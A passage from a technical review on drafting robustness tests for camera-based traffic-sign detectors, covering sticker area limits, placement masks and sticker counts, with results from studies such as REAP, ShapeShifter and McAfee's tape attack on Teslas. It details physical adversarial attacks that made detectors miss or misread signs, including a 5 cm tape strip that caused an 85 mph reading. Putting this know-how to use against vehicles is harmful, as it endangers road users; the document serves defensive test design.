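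Patch sizes given as a share of the whole image are the hardest to use. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a stop sign 100 pixels wide fills about 8,280 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. A sticker covering a tenth of that sign fills 0.04% of the image. A patch covering 10% of the image would be about 25 times as large as the sign.

Limiting a patch to a share of the image makes more sense for classifiers, whose input is already cropped to the sign, but how much of the sign the patch can cover still depends on the crop. *RED* (2024), which proposes new sign designs that classifiers can read more reliably, reports that a patch on 10% of the image lowered a road-sign classifier's accuracy from 82% to 75%. On a tightly cropped stop sign, that patch would cover 12% of the sign's face. With a margin of a tenth of the sign's width on every side, it would cover 17%.

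A patch's share of the image's width differs from its share of the image's area. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh) varied a patch from 10% to 30% of the image width in tests on household objects. Tripling a square patch's width multiplies its area by nine, so in a widescreen frame this range runs from 1.8% to 16% of the image's area.

Inches and centimetres need only the size of the sign. The table converts three sticker sets that recur in this section.

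| Stickers | 24-inch sign | 30-inch sign | 36-inch sign | 48-inch sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 × 10 inches | 21% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| One of 10 × 20 inches | 42% | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Do not fit | 54% | 37% | 21% |

The size of the sign also affects where the stickers can go. Two 20-inch bars, one above the other, fit on the 30-inch sign only if the gap between them is under about 6 cm, so they have to cover the middle of the sign, where the word STOP is. On the 36-inch sign the gap can be as wide as 28 cm, enough to leave most of the word uncovered.

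### How the REAP benchmark puts patches on real signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large-scale measurements of patch size on traffic signs. The benchmark contains 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. The team drew digital patches onto the photographed signs and tried to make each patch look as if it had been on the sign when the photograph was taken.

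They used two models for this. The perspective model takes four reference points on the sign's outline and works out how to stretch and tilt a flat picture of the sign to match the photograph, and the patch gets the same treatment. The lighting model adjusts the patch's brightness. If *P* is the brightness of a pixel in the digital patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, its brightness in the photograph is

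$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a sign in the shade, the 20th percentile might be 0.2 and the 80th 0.5. Then α is 0.3, and a white patch pixel becomes 0.5 and a black one 0.2, so the patch loses 70% of its contrast.

To check the models, the team photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and compared the real patches with drawn ones. The typical brightness error was about 0.11 on the same scale.

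The benchmark has a small patch of 10 by 10 inches, a medium one of 10 by 20 inches, and a large one made of two medium pieces. Hingun and colleagues prefer physical units to pixel counts because the units are more useful for judging the threat. But a photograph doesn't show a sign's actual size, so they gave each shape one standard size from US guidelines for expressways. An appendix to the longer version of the paper, *REAP* (2022), lists 915 mm (36 inches) for octagons, 750 mm for circles and 600 mm for squares. Hingun and colleagues acknowledge there that real signs of one type come in several sizes and that many of the photographs are from outside the United States.

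REAP's patch sizes are given in inches but work as shares of the sign face. Every octagon in the benchmark carries the small patch at 9% coverage, whether the real sign was 24 or 48 inches wide. For stop signs, the three patch sizes cover 9%, 19% and 37% of the face. A drafter who copies "10 by 10 inches" into a requirement for 24-inch signs would require more than twice the coverage that the benchmark tested with that patch.

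### REAP's results by patch size

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors with full access to each. They also attacked adversarially trained versions, whose training images carried patches. For each of 100 sign types, the attacker had five photographs and computed one patch for all signs of that type. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or assigned to the wrong type.

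| Detector | No patch | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

The small patch raised the missed-sign rate of the undefended detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the team concluded from this that patches threaten road signs less than earlier work had suggested. That conclusion fits the small patch much better than the large one, which made the same detectors miss half to three quarters of the signs. The benefit of adversarial training also depended on the patch's area. Training almost cancelled the small patch's effect on YOLOF, but YOLOF still missed 58%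 of signs with the large patch.

The adversarially trained DINO did better with patches than without them, but the patches can't really have helped. Hingun and colleagues suspect that its training overfitted to some patches. They also tried a patch of 50 by 50 inches, larger than any sign in the benchmark. It fooled the other five detectors more than 99% of the time, but the adversarially trained DINO only 66%. Either this detector recognizes many signs from their outline alone or the attack failed to find a good pattern. A run with the sign fully covered would be easy to add to any test. If a system still identifies the sign, its good results on small stickers should be rechecked.

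A simpler version of the benchmark sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size and gives the attacker 50 photographs per group. The team used it to compare realistic images with the usual synthetic ones, which are made by placing a clean drawing of a sign with a patch on it at a random position on a background photograph. Each cell of the next table gives the attack success rate on synthetic images, then on realistic ones.

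| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.3% / 56.1% | 99.6% / 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% / 38.9% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 100.0% / 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% / 28.0% | 72.6% / 38.4% | 96.4% / 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% / 5.1% | 77.3% / 23.5% | 98.8% / 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% / 12.7% | 81.7% / 34.7% | 98.9% / 64.3% |
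| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% / 0.1% | 33.9% / 0.1% | 52.7% / 4.3% |

Synthetic images overstated the attack's effect at every patch size. For stop signs alone, YOLOF's rates with the small patch were 86.5% on synthetic images and 18.6% on realistic ones. The ranking of the sign groups also differed between the two kinds of image, so a tester can't correct the synthetic rates by subtracting a fixed amount.

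Results also differ between the two versions of the benchmark. With the small patch, Faster R-CNN missed 15% of signs in the 100-type version and 51% in the 11-group version. The versions label signs differently and give the attacker different numbers of photographs, so the cause of the gap is hard to identify. Anyone who quotes the paper should use its tables. In the text, the small patch raises the missed-sign rate in the 11-group version by 8 to 12 points, but in the table the increase is 23 to 32.

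### What coverage explains

Averages over many sign shapes obscure how attack success varies with the share of the sign covered, which is the relation a drafter cares about most. The patch is the same size in inches on every sign, so it covers a larger share of smaller signs, and the appendix gives enough detail to compare coverage with success. The next table does this for the small patch on the undefended detectors, with coverage calculated from the standard sign sizes. It omits diamonds and pentagons because the listed widths and heights don't fully determine their areas.

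| Sign group | Coverage | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| Triangle | 18% | 65.7% | 58.7% | 11.1% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 65.6% | 92.3% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 23.8% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 41.4% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 2.9% |

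Coverage explains much of the variation in attack success. The attack succeeded on about half the signs or more in eight of the nine cases with at least 18% coverage, but never reached half at 15% or less. Among the three rectangles, success rates increased with coverage for all three detectors. But at around 9% to 10% coverage, the rates still ranged from 2% to 41%, so no single percentage is equally demanding for every sign. The upside-down triangle, the shape of a yield sign, may be hard to attack because few other signs look like it. If a supplier reports one average over all signs, strong results for several groups could hide a weak result for another.

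The rates also depend on how closely the attacker can fit the patch to a particular photograph. Hingun and colleagues compared their usual patches, one per sign group, with patches computed for each individual sign. At the small size, the per-sign patches raised the success rate against adversarially trained detectors from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF, and from 0.1% to 2.7% for DINO. The per-sign attack is unrealistic because a real attacker can't know in advance exactly how a sign will appear in a passing camera's image. It still gives a rough ceiling, although the team cut it from 1,000 optimization steps to 100 because the full version needed too much computing time.

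### Why lighting changes the answer

The lighting model mattered more than the perspective model. Without it, the patch appeared at full contrast, and the attack success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. The standard detection score fell by 14 and 17 points, respectively. Replacing the perspective model with plain shifting and scaling lowered that score by only 3 points and 1 point.

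For this comparison, Hingun and colleagues changed only how they drew a finished patch in the test image, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can ignore geometry when computing the patch.

Schack and colleagues' indoor tests support the point about lighting. Their digital patch worked equally well at every brightness they tried, but the printed one stopped working once the light was strong enough to saturate the camera image. When they changed the hue of the scene with a coloured lamp and then imitated the change in software, the detection score was 0.40 with the real patch and 0.14 with the digital one. A success rate for "10% coverage" measured with digitally pasted stickers at full contrast is therefore probably too high, so passing such a test is stronger evidence that a supplier's system is robust than failing it is that the system is vulnerable.

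REAP's detectors are several years old, so its rates aren't a reliable guide to what a current car will do. Its comparisons between sizes and between rendering methods will probably stay useful for longer. Even with newer detectors, the benchmark couldn't show whether a patch keeps working as a car approaches, because each photograph shows a sign from only one position. Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes do show this, but they cover far fewer objects.

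### Printed patches of several sizes

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small robot car. They used three patterns that an image generator had produced from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, along with plain white and plain black squares. Each patch came in three sizes, and the team tried three positions on the sign and five distances. At every setting, the car stood still for 15 seconds while the team logged the detector's confidence in "Stop" for each frame.

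The three patch sizes, 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2%, are shares of the camera image at the closest distance, 0.30 m. At 0.90 m, three times as far away, each patch fills a ninth as much of the image, so the "14%" patch fills about 1.6%. The table gives the change in confidence at four of the distances, averaged separately over the three computed patterns and the two plain squares.

| Size | 0.30 m | 0.38 m | 0.60 m | 0.90 m |
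|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, patterned / plain | −0.18 / +0.01 | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.02 / 0.00 | −0.01 / −0.02 |
| Medium, patterned / plain | −0.30 / −0.20 | −0.16 / −0.07 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.01 / −0.02 |
| Large, patterned / plain | −0.35 / −0.25 | −0.30 / −0.25 | −0.08 / −0.10 | −0.01 / −0.05 |

At 0.30 m, the small plain squares had no effect, so the effect of the small patches came entirely from their patterns. The large plain squares caused more than two thirds of the drop that the large patterned ones did, and at 0.60 m and beyond they caused a slightly larger drop. As the area grows, the test result therefore depends more on how well the system handles a partly covered sign and less on the adversarial pattern.

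These are changes in confidence, which don't translate directly into missed signs. The clean sign scored 0.78 at the closest distance, and the large patterns lowered that to about 0.43. A detector would still report the sign at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.50.

To separate the effect of a sticker's pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign, Liang and colleagues first put a plain grey square of the same size on each target. They then count the attack only on images in which the model still detects the target. Suppose that a grey square hides 30 of 100 stop signs from a detector, and that a patterned sticker hides those 30 and 28 more. The ordinary success rate is 58%. Subtracting the grey result gives 28 percentage points, while Liang and colleagues' conditional rate is 28 out of 70, or 40%. A pass mark should use the ordinary rate, because a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous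 whatever the reason. The grey square is useful earlier, for choosing the area limit. If it hides nearly as many signs as the patterned sticker does, the area is too large to show much about adversarial patterns.

The robot-car results also suggest that a larger area lets an attack work from farther away. The small patterns worked only at 0.30 m, the medium ones worked up to 0.38 m, and the large ones still had a modest effect at 0.60 m. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes a similar result outdoors, using printed squares placed under a traffic light to stop a detector from detecting a red light. A 45 cm square failed as the camera moved away. Squares of 60 cm and 75 cm did about equally well at all the distances tried, although the larger one had 56% more area. Past some size, extra area seems to add little, at least for a patch beside its target.

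A patch that works from farther away has more time to affect the detector as a car approaches. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) ran an attack on stop-sign detection for different lengths of time as a robot car approached. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials when it lasted half a second, 90% when it lasted one second, and 100% when it lasted three seconds. The exact times are specific to a slow indoor vehicle, but an area limit that looks safe at one distance may not be safe over a whole approach. Testers should therefore test each permitted size across the full range of distances.

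The limit also has to apply to the total area of all stickers on a sign. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a simulated appearing attack with a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt failed until the experimenters enlarged the pedestrian so that the pattern was as big as a stop sign. They then split the pattern between two pedestrians of normal size to increase the visible area. If the limit applied only to each sticker, an attacker could similarly put several side by side on a sign.

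### Whether visibility caps the area

There would be little reason to test stickers above a certain size if people were bound to notice them and act. Hingun and colleagues argue that patches of 10 by 10 inches or more are likely to draw attention, which may make them less of a threat. Eykholt and colleagues took the opposite view in 2017, shaping their stickers like graffiti and reasoning that most people "expect and ignore" it.

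Researchers also disagree about stickers of the same size. Hingun and colleagues included the large patch in their REAP benchmark because it is close in size to the pair of bars that Eykholt and colleagues used to attack detectors in 2018. The 2018 paper describes its stickers as visible but similar to graffiti or lighting effects that could pass as benign. Hingun and colleagues write that a patch of this size "surely breaches all notions of imperceptibility". Both can be right, since a sticker can be plainly visible without making anyone suspicious. Neither team tested its view on observers.

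*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that a car reads as a sign but people don't. The researchers showed 121 participants images from DiffSign and earlier attacks, and asked whether each was likely to appear in daily life. The share who said yes was 41% for DiffSign and ranged from 12% to 63% for the others. In the road tests, DiffSign was a poster 60 cm square, about 75% of the area of a 30-inch stop sign's face, and it made two production cars display a false sign in 97% of runs.

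The study didn't vary area, so it can't show at what area people start to notice. It does show that designs differ greatly in how ordinary they look. It also doesn't directly test whether drivers would notice a sticker, because a participant who has to judge a picture looks harder than a driver who passes a sign. Even after someone notices a sticker, cars keep passing it until someone reports it and someone else removes it.

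Area is a poor measure of visibility. Eykholt and colleagues' subtle poster fooled their classifier while covering the entire stop sign. A bright strip 2 cm wide around the rim of a 30-inch sign covers 10% of the face, the same as a 22 cm square in the middle, but the two would look very different. *The Outline of Deception* points to another trade-off, in which an attacker who is free to use any pattern can succeed with a smaller patch. Hingun and colleagues suggest that future work could allow large patches but restrict how far each pixel may change. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) evaluates patches of that kind in a driving simulator. To exclude conspicuous stickers, a limit on colour change is more direct than a limit on area.

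Legibility is a better reason to cap the area. A system can reasonably fail on a sign that people can't read either, and a drafter can test legibility with human observers. The DiffSign study also asked people whether each image contained a real sign of the type in question. For an ordinary sign, 90% said yes. For one of the earlier attacks, 68% said yes when the image included the word STOP and 26% when it didn't. A drafter could ask people the same question about stop signs with larger and larger stickers, and set the limit where the share who recognize the sign begins to fall. The effect of the word STOP suggests that this limit will depend heavily on whether the stickers cover the letters, so the drafter would need to repeat the test for each placement mask.

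### A relative or an absolute limit

An area limit can be relative, set as a percentage of the sign's area, or absolute, set in square centimetres. With a relative limit, a result from one sign size carries over to another if the tester scales the distances too. For example, a 24-inch stop sign at 20 m and a 48-inch one at 40 m look the same size in the camera image, so if stickers cover 10% of each in the same layout, the model receives nearly the same picture.

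A relative limit makes it easy to forget that attackers use stickers of ordinary sizes. A 10% limit allows 308 cm² on a 24-inch stop sign, about half a sheet of A4. A full sheet covers 20% of the sign, which is more than the system has been tested against. On a 48-inch sign, the same limit allows 1,231 cm², or almost two sheets.

An absolute limit covers an A4-sized sticker on every sign, but it gives suppliers a reason to test on the largest sign available. A system that withstands 625 cm² of stickers on a 48-inch sign has withstood only 5% coverage, which is weak evidence that it would withstand the same stickers on a 24-inch sign, where they cover 20%. REAP makes a subtler form of this mistake by specifying patch sizes exactly in inches while guessing the size of the sign.

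A drafter can combine a percentage limit with a fixed area by allowing stickers up to 10% of the sign face or 625 cm², whichever is larger. The fixed area sets the limit on the 24-inch and 30-inch signs, at 20% and 13% coverage, and the percentage sets it on the 36-inch and 48-inch signs, at 693 and 1,231 cm². The tester has to make a separate set of stickers for each sign size and report the results separately, because the coverage is not the same on all of them.

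## Setting where stickers may be placed

A 10% area limit applies equally to a sticker near the rim of a stop sign and one across the word STOP. A drafter can distinguish between them with a placement mask, which defines where stickers may go. Published attacks have used six kinds of mask.

| Mask | Where stickers may go | Attacker it describes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | Anywhere on the sign | Someone who can replace or repaint the sign | Changes to the scene behind the sign |
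| Background colour only | The plain area around the letters or symbol | Someone who wants people to keep reading the sign | Covering or redrawing the letters |
| Graffiti shapes | Inside outlines that resemble vandalism | Someone who needs the stickers to stay up for days | Other shapes, however effective |
| Symbol only | On the arrow, digits or letters | Someone who wants a small, subtle change | Stickers on the background |
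| Outer edge only | A narrow ring along the rim | Someone who expects drivers to look at the middle | Anything that touches the message |
| Free placement | Wherever a search finds the best spot | Someone who can try many positions on the model | Nothing on the face, unless a second mask closes part of it |

All six keep the pattern on the sign. *DARTS* (2018) points out that without this restriction, the attacker would use part of the permitted change on the background.

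The graffiti mask is the hardest to turn into a requirement. Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs as the words LOVE and HATE, but two laboratories could easily disagree about whether another outline looks like graffiti. A requirement can therefore include such a shape only as a fixed drawing.

They also tried a symbol-only mask on a printed Right Turn warning sign, so the pattern could change only the arrow. A stronger penalty on visible changes made the arrow look faded. Their classifier labeled the sign as Stop, the target, at 11 of the 15 camera positions and gave it other wrong labels at the remaining four. Its confidence in the wrong label never exceeded 52%.

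When attackers can choose where to place a sticker, their success depends on how well they search for a position. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) varied only the position and angle of ordinary decorative stickers. They worked mostly on face recognition, using a mask to keep stickers off the eyes and mouth, and then extended the method to traffic signs. Their most thorough search fooled one face-recognition model on 79.5% of the images, with about 11,600 queries per image. A search concentrated around promising positions reached 76.3% with 478 queries. This worked because successful positions lay close together on more than 96% of the faces where the attack succeeded at all. If the same is true of signs, a proper search is practical for testers.

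Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, searched for sticker positions by overlaying the outlines of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, then moving plain black or white rectangles around inside the region common to all three. For almost every colour combination of one or two stickers, they found a position that made the classifier misread all three signs. The evidence is limited because they used only three digitally edited Street View images and one classifier, LISA-CNN, which is easy to fool.

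### Leaving the letters clear

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked the Faster R-CNN detector with printed stop signs on which they changed only the red part. They had first tried to keep the sign recognizable by penalizing visible changes, but for the attack to survive printing and photography, they had to set the penalty so low that people had trouble recognizing the sign. Leaving the white letters unchanged let them alter the red part much more strongly while the word STOP still stood out.

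They made three patterns to get the sign recognized as a person, a sports ball, or anything other than a stop sign. They photographed each from 15 positions, then drove towards it from about 200 feet (61 m) away at 5 to 15 mph, with an unaltered stop sign beside it.

| Pattern | Positions where the attack succeeded, counting any wrong or missing answer | Drive-by frames in which the detector found the altered stop sign |
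|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 of 15 | 1 of 405 |
| Sports ball | 14 of 15 | 0 of 445 |
| Any wrong answer | 11 of 15 | 0 of 367 |

The detector found the unaltered sign in every frame. Fainter versions of the patterns succeeded much less often, at 2, 8 and 8 of the 15 positions.

A mask that protects the letters therefore doesn't make the test easy. Chen and colleagues expected that people would notice the patterns but still recognize a stop sign, though they didn't test this on anyone. The patterns' success also depended heavily on the model. Each of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs of the third pattern. The person pattern worked better on other models, and three of the seven found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer.

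### The edge-only attack

*The Outline of Deception* presents TSEP-Attack, which confines the pattern to a ring along the sign's outline. The paper argues that drivers look at the numbers and arrows in the middle, so a change at the rim may go unnoticed for longer.

They make the mask in three steps:

1. Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects in pictures, traces the sign. Because it sometimes traces the text inside the sign as well, the researchers keep only the largest outer contour and fill it in.
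2. They shrink the filled shape slightly and also expand it slightly. The band between the two versions is the ring.
3. They set the ring's width to 4% of the shorter side of the image. On average, the ring takes up less than 10% of the pixels.

The ring's width is a share of the image, so its width on a real sign depends on how much of the image the sign fills. In the researchers' 128-pixel images, 4% is about 5 pixels. If a 30-inch stop sign spans 100 of the 128 pixels, the ring is 3.9 cm wide, but if it spans 64 pixels, the ring is 6.1 cm wide. Expanding the shape can also put part of the ring past the edge of the sign, where a sticker can't be attached.

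A neural network then generates the pattern inside the ring. The researchers train it to lower the classifier's score for the correct sign, averaged over four simulated views, and add penalties on colour and texture. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + L_{\text{colour}} + g(\Delta E)\,L_{\text{texture}}, \qquad g(\Delta E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(12-\Delta E)}}$$

ΔE is the difference between the average colour of the pattern and that of the original ring, on a scale designed to match human perception. The colour term penalizes differences above 12, very bright or dark values that print badly, and strong saturation. The texture term compares the pattern's visual style, mix of fine and coarse detail, and smoothness with those of the original. The factor *g* delays the texture term until the colours are close. It is 0.0003 at a ΔE of 14, 0.5 at 12 and 0.9997 at 10.

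These terms are penalties, so none of them guarantees that a pattern is inconspicuous. The researchers cite a scale on which differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable, but their threshold is 12. They plan a study with human observers but have so far relied on image-similarity scores. On one of these, an ordinary square patch scored closer to the original sign (0.959) than the edge ring did (0.929). Such a score probably reflects how much of the picture changed more than how suspicious the change looks.

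The digital tests used 265 images of Chinese signs from 53 classes, all of which the models classified correctly when clean. The best success rates during training were 84% on GTSRB-CNN, 92% on MobileNetV3, 89% on ResNet18 and 80% on ResNet50. Wider rings worked better in a comparison of 2%, 4% and 6% rings on ResNet18.

The "limited query budget" the paper reports for these results is a limit of 100 rounds of training, not a limit on queries to a closed system. Each round uses four simulated views, so the model processes each image 400 times, and the attacker also needs the model's internal gradients. A drafter therefore can't use these rates to set a query limit for a black-box test.

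For the physical test, the researchers printed complete altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, at angles of 0° and 15° to either side. They cropped the photos by hand or with software before classification. They used the patterns generated with GTSRB-CNN because these had transferred best in the digital tests. The patterns fooled GTSRB-CNN in 78% of cases and the other three models in 43% to 52%. The success rate fell with distance but hardly changed with angle.

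If a printed sign filled the width of the sheet, seeing it from 1.5 m is like seeing a 30-inch sign from about 5.4 m. The study did not test edge stickers on real signs or film them from a car. The results are a good reason for a mask to allow stickers on the rim, but they provide little evidence about the risk at normal driving distances.

### A short strip of tape on a digit

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, gives the clearest example of a tiny sticker with a large effect. It describes 18 months of work that began with McAfee's own classifier and a webcam. The classifier still read signs correctly when the team blocked part of them or put stickers in random places. Only a set of four stickers in specific places made it misread a 35 mph sign.

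The team then showed the stickered sign to two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The cars read it as 85, and kept doing so as the researchers removed the stickers one at a time, even when only a piece of black electrical tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long remained, extending the middle bar of the 3. One car began to accelerate towards 85 mph under cruise control, although this seemed to happen only when the driver first switched the function on with a double tap of the lever.

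The strip covered 0.2% of the sign's face if the tape had the usual width of three quarters of an inch and the sign measured 24 by 30 inches, a common American size. A 10% area limit would allow about 50 times as much. The random stickers and the tape were tested on different systems, so McAfee's account isn't a controlled comparison of positions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides a controlled comparison for digital images of German signs. A patch on the most influential spot succeeded 90% of the time, while a patch with four times the area at a random spot succeeded 4% of the time.

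McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with what was then Mobileye's latest camera. It did not appear susceptible, but the team called this testing "very limited". Mobileye had told McAfee that its more recent cameras handled these cases. McAfee's results are therefore good evidence about one generation of camera, but weak evidence about whether cars on sale now are susceptible.

### Whether people can still read the sign

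The tape test is hard to interpret because the attack success rate combines two different failures. A pattern can make the model misclassify a sign that people still read correctly, or a sticker can remove or change the information so that people misread the sign too. For example, if somebody covers the 1 on a Speed Limit 15 sign with white vinyl, the sign now reads 5, and a model that outputs 5 has read it correctly. Both count as successful attacks because the model's output is compared with the original sign.

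A better vision model can help with the first failure, but for the second, the car needs information from another source, such as a map of speed limits. Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were adding such maps.

McAfee and Mobileye disagreed about whether the tape could also mislead human drivers. According to The Drive, McAfee had looked for changes that would leave the sign easily recognizable as 35. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign didn't realize anyone had altered it. Mobileye replied that such a change can also fool human drivers, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A person who notices no alteration may have read 35 or 85, so McAfee's observation doesn't settle the matter. Asking a few dozen people what number they saw would have largely settled it.

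### A rule for digits and symbols

A workable rule combines a limit on each character with a check by human readers.

The limit should apply to each digit, letter or symbol separately. If stickers may cover 10% of the word STOP, an attacker can use the entire allowance on one letter and cover about 40% of it. The limit also has to include the gaps between the strokes. McAfee's tape extended the 3 into the white space around it, so a limit on how much of the black digit a sticker may hide would have missed most or all of the strip. The drafter can draw a box around each character and allow stickers to cover at most 10% of the strokes and 10% of the gaps inside it. No experiment has established that 10% is the right value, and the drafter should adjust it after the first reader tests.

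Even this limit would allow the tape, which covers about 2% of the 70-square-inch box around a digit 10 inches high and 7 inches wide. A percentage low enough to exclude the tape would exclude nearly every sticker. The drafter could also prohibit stickers in the colour of the characters from touching a stroke. That would remove the tape from this test, but other changes could still alter a digit, so the reader check remains necessary.

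Kazoom and colleagues offer a simple model for such a check. They call a patch realistic if at least 8 of 10 people judge that it blends into the scene. To check legibility, the tester should ask "What does this sign tell you to do?" and give no list of answers to choose from. Ten readers are too few, because a sign that 30% of people misread would still get at least eight correct answers 38% of the time. Correct answers from all of 59 readers would be much better evidence, because that would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate of misreading were 5% or more.

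Readers should see the sign briefly and at the size it would appear from a driver's seat, since almost anyone can work out an altered digit with enough time. Some people will misread even a clean sign this way, so another group should see clean signs for the same length of time. If that group also makes mistakes, the viewing time is too short.

Before the vehicle test begins, the readers should judge whether the sign is still legible with each sticker design on it. If they judge only the designs that fooled the car, a supplier can look for reasons to call those signs illegible.

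### The case for testing the symbol too

A critic can object that a rule protecting the symbol excludes some of the most effective attacks. The faded arrow misled the classifier at all 15 positions, and McAfee's tape is cheaper and easier to apply than any computed pattern. Real attackers have no reason to stay within the mask, and dirt or vandalism may cover a digit even when no one means to fool a camera.

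The objection is sound, but testers can address it with a separate symbol test, which keeps the two kinds of failure apart. In the main test, people can read every sign, so the car should too. In the symbol test, stickers may go on the characters, and some signs will be ambiguous or plainly changed. The tester should count original readings, wrong readings and failures to read separately. The pass mark should limit wrong readings, because a car that reports nothing can use a map or leave the decision to the driver.

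This scoring makes a large difference for the faded arrow. The classifier misread the sign at all 15 positions, but with less than 30% confidence at nine of them. A system that withheld answers below 30% would have given no reading at those nine and a wrong one at the other six. The ordinary success rate is 100% with or without that cutoff.

This solution works only if both tests are compulsory and both results are reported. Otherwise a supplier could pass the main test and advertise resistance to stickers in general. The symbol test should report separately on designs that passed the reader check but broke the character limit, as the tape might have, because readers could still read those signs correctly and the car should too.

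### Writing the mask in sign coordinates

Most published masks, including RP2's, are specific to one image or one model. Pavlitska and colleagues resized their sign images to 32 by 32 pixels, so if a 30-inch sign fills the picture, one pixel covers 2.4 cm, which is wider than electrical tape. The edge ring changes with the crop, and "the red part of the sign" depends on where someone sets the boundary between red and white in a faded photograph.

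Two laboratories will use the same mask if it is a drawing of the sign with measurements. For the 30-inch stop sign, with letters about 25 cm high, a mask that closes the whole word could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin and axes | Centre of the face, seen from the front; *x* to the right and *y* up, in cm |
| Sign outline | Octagon with corners at (±38.1, ±15.8) and (±15.8, ±38.1) |
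| Closed area (0) | Rectangle with corners at (±32, ±13) |
| Open area (1) | The rest of the face: 3,148 cm², or 65% |
| Fit | The entire sticker must lie in the open area |
| Tolerance | 0.5 cm in position and 2° in rotation |

A laboratory that enters the corners and gets a different figure for the open area has made a mistake. Without the rule on fit, a laboratory might require only the sticker's centre to be in the open area and let half the sticker cover a letter. To allow limited coverage of the letters, the drafter can replace the closed rectangle with four boxes, one for each letter, and give the permitted percentages for each.

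This mask allows stickers on the rim as well as patterns on the red background. For a stop sign of another size, the laboratory multiplies all the coordinates by the ratio of the signs' widths but keeps the tolerance at the same number of centimetres.

A laboratory that adds stickers digitally also has to transfer the mask to its photographs. A point (*x*, *y*) on a flat sign appears in the image at

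$$u=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad v=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

The eight numbers *h*₁ to *h*₈ describe the camera's view of the sign. Each known point gives two equations, so four corners of the octagon are enough to calculate all eight. The requirement should specify which four corners to use, because small errors in marking them shift the mask, and the shift is smaller when the corners are far apart.

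The tester should try each design at the specified position and at the limits of the placement tolerance, and record the results for each position. Wei and colleagues found that slightly misplaced stickers still worked on faces, but this may not hold for every sign. If a sticker fools the system at the specified position but fails when moved by 0.5 cm, a second laboratory may be unable to reproduce the result.

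## Setting the number and shape of stickers

An attacker bound by a coverage limit and a placement mask can still choose how many stickers to use. On the 30-inch stop sign, a 10% limit allows 481 cm² of stickers. One sticker of that size can hide one feature, while five squares just under 10 cm wide can cover parts of five features. If a classifier can recognize the sign from any of several features, partly covering all of them may be more effective than hiding one completely.

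A higher number also gives the tester far more arrangements to try. If the mask has 100 allowed positions and the stickers are identical, *k* stickers have

$$\binom{100}{k}=\frac{100!}{k!\,(100-k)!}$$

possible arrangements. The times in the table are for a computer that checks 100 altered images per second, using one photograph and one sticker design.

| Stickers | Arrangements | Time to check them all |
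|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4,950 | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 161,700 | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 11 hours |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 9 days |

If each of the five stickers may also point in eight directions, the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 8⁵, or 32,768. A laboratory can print and photograph only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to search on a computer first.

### Ordinary stickers on eleven classifiers

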